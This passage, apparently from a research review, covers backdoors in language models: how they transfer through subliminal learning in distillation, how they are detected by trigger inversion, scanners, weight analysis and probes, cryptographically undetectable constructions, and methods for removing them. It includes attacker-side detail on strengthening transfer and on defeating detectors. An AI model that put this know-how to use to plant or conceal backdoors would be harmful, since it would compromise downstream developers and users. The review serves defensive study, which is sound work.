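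The students started from the original model and trained on these sequences for 16 passes. At each position, they learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence. The table gives the share of French answers to 400 questions for each condition.

| Student | Female names from the teacher's training | New female names | New prompt wording | Male names or no name |
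|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Second | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Third | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

The trigger transferred more reliably than the behaviour. The students answered in French on fewer than a quarter of the prompts with a female name, but never on prompts without one. Each student gave no French answers in 400 responses per control, so the true rate for any one student and control is probably below 1%. Results were similar for new names, which suggests that the students had learned something about female names in general. The controls included no near misses, such as "my sister" or "the queen", so they do not show how precisely the students had learned the trigger.

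Dubiński and colleagues don't report results for a student trained on numbers generated by a clean teacher in this experiment. Strictly, the definition of inheritance requires that comparison, but a clean model would be very unlikely to answer English questions in French only for women.

Selecting the sequences probably helped the transfer. A developer would have no reason to keep the answers most typical of a backdoored teacher, but an attacker who publishes a ready-made dataset could keep them.

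#### Numbers without probabilities

A developer who has only the teacher's written numbers gets a much weaker signal. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with one student and 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as before. The student first answered a triggered prompt in French after about 3.4 million sequences. The share of triggered prompts it answered in French reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, when training ended. The share was again 0.0% for prompts with male names or no names.

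The 17.0% comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so 8.5% is the fairer figure for a developer who trains to the end. The teacher was also different, so neither figure can be compared directly with the 23.5%. Still, the result explains why an experiment with a few thousand text examples, such as the one by Mansurov and colleagues, might find no transfer.

### Conditions for transfer

Subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for the skill of counting the letters in a phrase. A Nemotron student of a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student of a clean Qwen model. Direct training on the task, however, raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

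The rule has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Number sequences may be unusually poor at carrying traits between models, because models differ more in how they represent numbers than in how they use ordinary language. Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor passes between different models.

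Transfer depends almost as much on which weights the student trains. The main backdoor experiment used LoRA adapters of rank 8 on only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. When teacher and student had adapters on the other layers too, the students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. Raising the student's rank to 32 did not increase transfer, while rank 1 on all layers gave 3.5%. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting adapters to attention layers is not standard practice.

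For animal preferences, Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which differed between animals, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer when they fully fine-tuned three language models. But training all the weights does not always prevent transfer, since the small digit classifiers learned subliminally that way. Cloud and colleagues also found strong effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

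Even when a trait transfers, how often the student shows it can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student under a system prompt that named it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The system prompt had become an accidental trigger for the trait, which had no trigger in the teacher. A developer who tests a student under a system prompt not used in training may therefore miss a transferred trait.

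### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem explains why imitation can pass on a trait, but not how a language model encodes a preference for owls in numbers. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that certain tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues then removed such tokens from the data and found that the preference still transferred.

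They traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), most of the transfer disappeared when the student did not train on these positions. Dubiński and colleagues' selection of typical answers probably increased the share of such positions, which may be part of why it worked.

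Divergence tokens show where the signal is, and Blank and colleagues argue that what the student learns from it is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculated one by averaging the change that the system prompt makes to the teacher's activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students barely acquired the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the system prompt, the numbers that model wrote passed on the preference.

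The students had learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Blank and colleagues could also predict which of 16 animals would transfer by measuring how well each animal's vector worked when added directly. They explain the role of the shared base model by proposing that a vector affects both meaning and arbitrary choices, such as which number comes next. The filter removes the effects on meaning from the data, but the effects on arbitrary choices remain, and these differ from model to model.

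Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, provide evidence that the connection between the numbers and the animal is arbitrary. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The average change in preference was 1.9 times as large as without noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If the numbers were meaningfully associated with the animal, the noise should have weakened that association.

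Their other results fit the steering-vector account less well. Students of a teacher with an added vector learned that vector, but students of a teacher with a system prompt did not, even when their preferences changed as much. Hadley and Gultepe used different models and calculated their vectors differently from Blank and colleagues, so the two groups may not have been looking for the same thing.

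Letter counting is also difficult to explain with a single vector. Dubiński and colleagues' best student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher skilled at the task. The best single vector they found by direct optimisation reached 48.8%. On phrases with more occurrences of the letter than those in the teacher's training, the student scored 11.1% and the vector 0.0%.

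A constant vector can produce a backdoor, even though a backdoor's effect must depend on the prompt. The teacher in the 4.5-million-sequence experiment was the original model with one vector added in its tenth layer. Later layers combine that vector with information from the prompt, so its effect can depend on a name. The backdoor result therefore does not rule out the steering-vector account.

#### Related traits

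Students do not always learn the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training a student on one teacher's data changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's preferred answer. For instance, training on data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

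Amjith and colleagues found that a student can pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without picking up whether the teacher liked or disliked it. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. If backdoors transfer this imprecisely, a test for the exact target behaviour could miss a related one, but nobody in these studies checked the French-speaking students for related behaviours.

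### Ten generations of students

Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, so a trait could pass from one model to the next. Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned the first teacher on 90 examples about owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen2.5 model, trained only on number sequences generated by the previous model.

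The first teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its previous value with each generation.

Across generations, the students' activations changed more slowly than their answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each student had moved from the original model in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation still had about 57% of the teachers' shift in a late layer. Without the default system prompt, these students never mentioned owls but still had the shift, so a student can contain a trait that its answers do not reveal. The researchers then added each student's average shift to the original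 model, also without the system prompt. At the greatest strength, the model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers on average, ranging from 6.7% to 35.0% across students.

These figures describe favourable chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because unusually many of their answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers made the same way, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and a chain whose teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers died out. The French backdoor also starts much weaker than a preference for owls and was already down to 23.5% after one generation, so it may not last nearly as long.

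### Filtering teacher-generated data

A content filter cannot prevent this kind of transfer. The filters in these experiments removed everything except numbers, and the traits passed anyway. It is still worth searching the data for triggers and harmful answers and removing them, because those examples transfer a backdoor most efficiently. But finding none does not show that the teacher had no backdoor.

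Changing the training setup is likely to help more. The most effective precaution is to use a teacher whose base model differs from the student's, though developers often have good reason to start the student from the teacher's weights, which can improve distillation. Training on written answers instead of probabilities also greatly weakens the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal. The paraphrase should come from another model, because Blank and colleagues found that a teacher's own paraphrases can pass on its traits.

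Holding the student close to the original model early in training is less reliable. When Kitkana and Arora tried this on their digit classifier, it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Removing the harmful part of each training step worked, but it requires the developer to know the trait in advance.

For an attacker, unrelated data is still a poor way to spread a backdoor. To reach 23.5%, Dubiński and colleagues trained their student models on 90,000 selected sequences 16 times, using the teacher's probabilities and an unusual choice of layers. Fu and colleagues reached a higher rate with only about 50 prompts that contained the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues also tested only the French backdoor, which had a harmless target behaviour, in a single 9-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the larger and more varied datasets used in commercial distillation could strengthen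 the transfer, but they have not tested this.

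## Whether a downstream developer can detect a backdoor

A developer who downloads a base model has its weights and can run it on any input. The developer does not know the trigger or the target behaviour, and usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, because benchmark questions almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it, and the developer would then see a single odd answer. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers only the prompts that the testers think of, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers. If testers get a harmful answer, they can't easily tell whether a backdoor or weak safety training caused it.

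### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected output and searches for an input change that causes it. For an image classifier f and a class c, the examiner looks for the change δ that minimises

mean loss( f(x + δ), c ) + λ‖δ‖

The first term is small when the changed images receive the label c. The second term keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance. The examiner repeats the search for every class and compares the results. Suppose nine classes of road sign each need a patch of about 300 pixels, but 15 pixels are enough to make the model label any sign a speed limit. The unusually small patch suggests a backdoor.

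Classifiers trained on clean data can have weaknesses similar to backdoors, so finding such a weakness does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these weaknesses "natural Trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Several teams submitted detectors, and the standards institute NIST and other laboratories tested them on models the teams had not seen. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

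The detectors often failed on unfamiliar models. The testers ran detectors from three rounds of image classification, held in 2020 and 2021, on the models from the other rounds. Several did well on their own round and poorly on the others, although one team's later detectors worked more broadly. A detector's score on the models it was built for is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a downloaded model.

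TrojAI's tests on large language models were small. One 2024 round had 12 test models based on Llama 2 7B, six of them backdoored, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). A detector that classified all 12 correctly could still miss more than a third of such backdoors in other models.

### Models without fixed output classes

An image encoder outputs an embedding, so the examiner has no list of classes to try. DECREE, which Shiwei Feng and others published in 2023, searches for a small change that gives all images nearly the same embedding. In the notation above, it replaces the first term with

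−mean s( f(xᵢ + δ), f(xⱼ + δ) )

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and xᵢ and xⱼ are different images. No labels or downstream task are necessary. The method suits attacks such as BadEncoder, which give all triggered images one embedding and use a small patch as the trigger. TransTroj's trigger changes every pixel slightly, so a test based on the size of the patch may be less reliable against it.

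Searching for a trigger is also harder in text than in images, because an examiner can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the output moves in the right direction, but cannot change a word slightly. LMSanitator, a 2024 method by Chengkun Wei and others, searches for the fixed output vectors that task-agnostic attacks assign to triggered text, rather than for the trigger words. The developer can then check whether an input to the finished system produces one of those vectors.

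Neither method suits a backdoor that has to produce a whole command, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. A generative model can write any sequence of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are more than 10²² possible five-token targets, too many to test one by one.

A backdoor's trigger is hard to recover even when the harmful output is known. In a 2023 competition, entrants received the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers that caused them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding some input that forced the output was much easier than finding the real trigger. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. Many strings can force a language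 model to produce a given output, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that backdoored language models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrows the search for the trigger by extracting training examples from the model. It needs only the model's files.

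The scanner first gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often close to one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

The third step scores each candidate string x on a few ordinary prompts:

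L(x) = mean( α L_attn + β L_ent + γ L_div )

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of three signs of a trigger. L_attn is low when the model's processing of the prompt draws little on the candidate string. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly interacted with one another. L_ent is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, as it does when it outputs a fixed target. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

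The main test used 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger was present. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods, which Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on four of the model families.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
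| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT reconstructs a backdoor's target output rather than its trigger, using the fact that each token of a planted target strongly predicts the next. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. It detected the backdoor in none of these models unless the researchers supplied the exact target. Both methods did worse than their developers had reported, though the comparison comes from a competing team.

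The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A backdoor is easier to find when inexact triggers can activate it. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it exactly.

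#### How far the results apply

In the tests behind the 88% figure, Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model, the training method and the random choices, but planted the same trigger and the same sentence each time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers.

The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 5% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections on a model hub. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded models had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about nine of them along with about 50 clean ones.

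The search for candidates assumes no knowledge of the target, but the last step uses a measure chosen for it. For the fixed sentence, this step measures how similar the model's answers to different prompts become, and for insecure code it counts security flaws. A backdoor that uploads credentials would need another measure. So although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target, the developer still has to guess what kinds of harm to look for.

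Some backdoors also have no fixed string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an independent test of the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not repeat the scanner's full procedure, since it used only one sampling setting and 30-token texts, but it suggests that a topic or style is much harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

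### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the difference between a suspect model and a trusted one. For each weight matrix, the difference is

ΔW = W − W_ref

where W_ref comes from the trusted model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to recognise a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. The method calculates a score s(t) for each token t in the vocabulary.

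The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned about five clean models and measured how unusual each token's score was compared with theirs:

z(t) = ( s(t) − mean of clean scores for t ) / ( standard deviation of clean scores for t )

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest z belonged to the trigger. The models were GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M, both with fewer than half a billion parameters. Detection by weight analysis tends to get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which another method separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

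An attacker who knows the detection method can defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the attacker's training loss as a penalty, the method recovered none of the triggers, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%.

The need for a trusted model is a more basic problem for inherited backdoors. The method would suit a developer who trusts the original model but has downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned version of it. When the original is the suspect, as Kimi K2.5 would be for Cursor, the developer has no trusted model to use as W_ref. Using the original anyway would hide any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning had left unchanged, because the subtraction would remove it.

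### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while it processes an input. One way to build a probe is to collect activations h for two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and take the difference between their averages:

w = mean h(A) − mean h(B)

The score for a new input is w · h. If the activations for an unwanted behaviour lie in the direction w, triggered inputs score higher than others.

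Probes have done very well on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of sleeper agents in which probes ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even with generic pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of the activations separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger made these models switch from English to French or German, and the researchers used the known triggers to find the features.

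A developer could therefore build a probe without knowing the trigger, but would have no triggered inputs on which to test it or set its threshold. A probe also can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when the trigger is present. It is more useful as an alarm in the finished system, where it needs a very low false alarm rate. If ten inputs in a million contained the trigger, a probe that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary inputs would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

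Switching off whatever a probe detects may also leave the backdoor working. In *LLM Forensics*, some features detected the trigger reliably but did not control the change of language.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detection methods cannot catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could sell applicants a small change to their application, such as to a few digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

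The proofs use "undetectable" in two senses, both of which assume that the examiner has a reasonable but limited amount of computing time. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the examiner cannot find it by running the model as many times as that limit allows. It is white-box undetectable if the examiner cannot distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

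#### Signatures as triggers

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker treats one part of the input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h′(m, σ) = the attacker's answer, if σ is a valid signature of m

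h′(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise

This resembles Gu and colleagues' picture of two networks side by side, with a signature checker as the trigger detector. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h and h′ differ. The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

An examiner with the weights might notice the signature checker, since the construction does not hide it, but still could not find an input that activates the backdoor. Trigger inversion would therefore fail. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models.

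#### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box construction applies to a much simpler kind of classifier:

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) )

Honest training draws each vector gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction. Adding a secret vector k to the input moves every gᵢ · x by almost exactly half a unit, apart from whole numbers, which don't affect the cosine. Since

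cos( 2π( t + ½ ) ) = −cos( 2πt )

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. The proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, called lattices, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on similar assumptions.

The company in the example could follow the bank's training procedure exactly, using the bank's data, and tamper only with the random numbers. Unlike the signature backdoor, however, this one could be reused by anyone who saw one application before and after the change, since subtracting the two gives k, which works on any other application.

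#### Persistence under later training

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network is about the same size, with one extra layer. Changing any single weight has no effect on its output, as if it stored three copies of each number and used the middle one. The gradient is therefore zero for every loss, so training does not change the weights.

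The theorem is of limited use to an attacker because its construction freezes the whole model along with the backdoor. A developer who tried to fine-tune all the weights would see no improvement and soon become suspicious, though one who trained only a new output layer might not notice. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive training.

### Replies to the undetectability results

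Later work gives stronger theoretical guarantees, but only for restricted kinds of model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoored deep networks that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish from honestly trained ones. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the other layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor gives two different inputs almost the same output, so a system could overlook a change from one to the other, but it doesn't let the attacker choose what the output is.

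Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the cosine construction from 2022. Its backdoor is undetectable but gives the attacker no special power, because someone without the secret key can find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's.

The proofs are difficult to extend to ordinary trained networks because no simple distribution describes the weights that training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for such networks, hidden as one extra direction of variation in a layer's weights. The paper acknowledges that the 2022 proofs do not apply directly and only conjectures that no practical test would find the backdoor.

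Kaneko argues that backdoors planted by poisoning cannot have cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker trains a model on m examples, labelled according to whether they contain the trigger, and the model learns to react to the trigger in new inputs. A defender with m examples labelled the same way could run the same training to learn to recognise the trigger. If a trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

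Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. The attacker's models reacted to between 81% and 92% of new lists containing the trigger, and defenders with as many labelled examples as the attacker classified between 85% and 93% of lists correctly. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both attacker and defender did no better than guessing on new lists.

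The result does not help a developer much in practice, because it assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Anyone who knows the target behaviour can already check a suspected trigger by running the model, but finding the trigger is difficult. Kaneko also tested defenders who obtained their examples through trigger inversion, using the known target sentence in the search. This worked for triggers made of a few strings but usually failed for triggers that required ten strings together. The argument also excludes attackers who edit weights directly, as Kurita and colleagues did with their word vectors.

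#### Defence without detection

If detection can be impossible, a developer might try to disable any backdoor without first finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one way to do this while the model is in use. The developer replaces the classifier's answer for an input x with its average answer for many random points near x. If the attacker's change to x is much smaller than the averaging distance σ, the original and altered inputs have nearly the same neighbours and so get nearly the same answer.

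This works regardless of what the weights contain, but the developer must know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. A larger σ gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can plan a bigger change. The approach also assumes that nearby inputs should have similar answers. That is reasonable for pixels or loan amounts, but a comment in a code file has no obvious nearby inputs to average over.

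Kaneko writes that Goldwasser and others published another method in 2025, called oblivious defence, that removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers it the natural choice for a defender who cannot obtain examples of the trigger.

### Scanning before and after the developer's training

A developer can scan the base model, the finished downstream model, or both. The table shows the expected results, based on how the attacks and detection methods work.

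| Backdoor | Scan before the developer's training | Scan after it |
|---|---|---|
| Active at release, fixed trigger | Best chance, because the backdoor is at full strength | May miss a weakened backdoor that an attacker can still use |
| Training-activated | Probably misses it, because the trigger has little or no effect | Can find it if the training has activated it |
| Fixed embedding in an encoder | Needs a method such as DECREE | Can use ordinary trigger inversion on the new classes |
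| Passed on by distillation | Can examine only the teacher | Can find it in the student, possibly with a broader or narrower trigger |
| Signature-based | Cannot find a working trigger | Cannot find one unless training has broken the backdoor |

The first row matters most for generative models. A scanner like Microsoft's flags a model when a candidate trigger changes its answers across a whole set of prompts, so it might miss a trigger that works only one time in five, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent.

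Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's memory of the attacker's examples. The models in Microsoft's main tests had learned the backdoor in their most recent training. After thousands of further steps on a developer's own data, a model may reproduce that data instead of the attacker's, which would leave the scanner with no candidate triggers.

Scanning only before fine-tuning would probably miss a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. A short trial run of fine-tuning, followed by a scan, could reveal it before the developer starts the full run. The trial should use the same optimiser and learning rate as the full run, because activation depends heavily on both.

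Scanning twice is better than scanning once, but two clean results don't rule out a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks made at another, and that how well a defence worked also depended on the model. Microsoft's scanner could miss a trigger based on a topic or writing style both times, and a probe would have nothing to detect until the attacker used the trigger.

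## Whether further training can remove a backdoor

A developer who suspects that a base model has a backdoor can try to train it away. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) counts a removal as successful if the model then answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and answers all other prompts as before. The paper assumes that the defender knows the trigger, which makes this easy to check, but a developer who has inherited a backdoor usually doesn't know it.

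Further training can erase a backdoor, so that the trigger has no effect, or weaken it, so that the trigger causes the target behaviour less often. It can also reroute the backdoor, so that the trigger causes a different unwanted action, or leave it unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often the original target behaviour occurs, so it cannot distinguish erasure from rerouting.

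The ASR also doesn't measure whether the model still recognises the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by training agents to write a fixed phrase whenever they detected a trigger, before carrying out the attacker's action. The recognition rate is the share of triggered inputs on which this phrase appears. An agent with a recognition rate of 100% and an ASR of 0% still detects the trigger but no longer carries out the attacker's action. Later training might restore the action more easily in such an agent than in one that no longer detects the trigger, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

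### Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2018, was designed for image classifiers and is now mainly of historical interest. It relies on some neurons in a backdoored network responding mostly to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues had seen in their road-sign network. The developer runs the model on clean inputs, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. An attacker can resist the pruning by placing the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate.

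Fu and colleagues later tested fine-pruning on a 3-billion-parameter language model that had acquired a backdoor through on-policy distillation. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate from 89.2% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning on clean data without pruning lowered it to 55.0%, and the difference between the two results is well within the variation between runs.

Neural attention distillation, which Yige Li and others published in 2021, uses distillation to remove a backdoor. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data and uses that copy as the teacher. The original model is the student, and learns to match the pattern of activity in the teacher's intermediate layers. The method assumes that fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher.

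In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods on language models that classified film reviews. Without a defence, the backdoors had an average ASR of at least 94% in every model. The table gives the average ASR for three triggers after each defence.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation | Fine-mixing | Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
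| Mistral 7B | 41.5% | 60.1% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 55.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

The averages hide large differences between triggers. In the Mistral model, neural attention distillation lowered the ASR of a one-word trigger to 1.0% but left a phrase trigger at 93.2%. Fine-mixing did better, but it blends the suspect weights with those of a clean model, and a developer who suspects the base model may not have a clean one.

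Distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher, which is how clean students picked up backdoors in the attacks described earlier. It can also help remove a backdoor when the backdoored student learns from a cleaner teacher. A teacher made by clean fine-tuning would probably still have had the backdoor in the Llama and Qwen models, where such fine-tuning left the ASR at about 90%.

A developer who has a trusted base model can instead use it as the student and distil the suspect model's skills into it. The student starts without a backdoor, but it can still acquire one from the teacher.

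### Filtering the teacher's signal

In Fu and colleagues' defence for on-policy distillation, described earlier, the developer compares the teacher's next-token probabilities for the original prompt, q, with those for a reworded prompt, q′. At each token of the student's answer, the difference is

s = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(q′‖m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and m is the average of q and q′. If s exceeds a threshold, the student learns from q′ instead of q.

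Suppose the model either refuses or complies, and the trigger raises the probability of complying from 5% to 90%. Then s is about 0.43, above the recommended threshold of 0.0025, so the filter blocks the signal. If the trigger only raises the probability from 10% to 13%, s is about 0.001 and the signal passes. The filter can therefore miss a backdoor that consists of many small changes.

Fu and colleagues compared the filter with four other defences on the same Llama student, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts.

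| Defence | ASR | FTR | Conditional Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Fu and colleagues' filter | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION, which deletes out-of-place words from prompts | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

The filter and ONION reduced the trigger's effect about equally, but the student trained with the filter complied with far fewer harmful requests overall.

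The filter makes the student less capable even at the recommended threshold. Raising the threshold to eight times that value increased the student's score on following instructions from 71.3% to 78.1% and its score on general knowledge from 59.8% to 64.3%, but the ASR was 40.0%. Fu and colleagues do not report these scores for a student trained without the filter, so the total loss in capability is unknown. The developer also needs a second set of teacher probabilities for every answer and a way to reword the prompts. Choosing the best threshold is difficult because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

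### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A developer cannot directly train a model to ignore an unknown trigger. In several recent methods, the developer therefore plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

Lin and colleagues attribute their success with this approach to what they call answer overwriting, in which strong training on the new backdoor makes the attacker's trigger produce the new backdoor's answer too. Teaching the model to answer normally then corrects its response to both triggers. Their method plants two known backdoors and adds a loss meant to make the overwriting more complete by bringing the two backdoors' internal representations closer together.

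Huang and colleagues tested the approach on agents built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The agents did banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers were a city or range of internet addresses in the system prompt, the language of the user's request, or a formal writing style. The target behaviours included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password.

The researchers installed an original backdoor, A, and then a known backdoor, B, with a different trigger and action. They describe B's response as benign but chose B's actions from the same harmful list as A's. A real defender would choose a harmless action, which would make rerouting less dangerous.

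Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments. B failed to install in 15 of them, so only the other 100 show what installing B does to A.

| Effect of installing B on A | How they classified it | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
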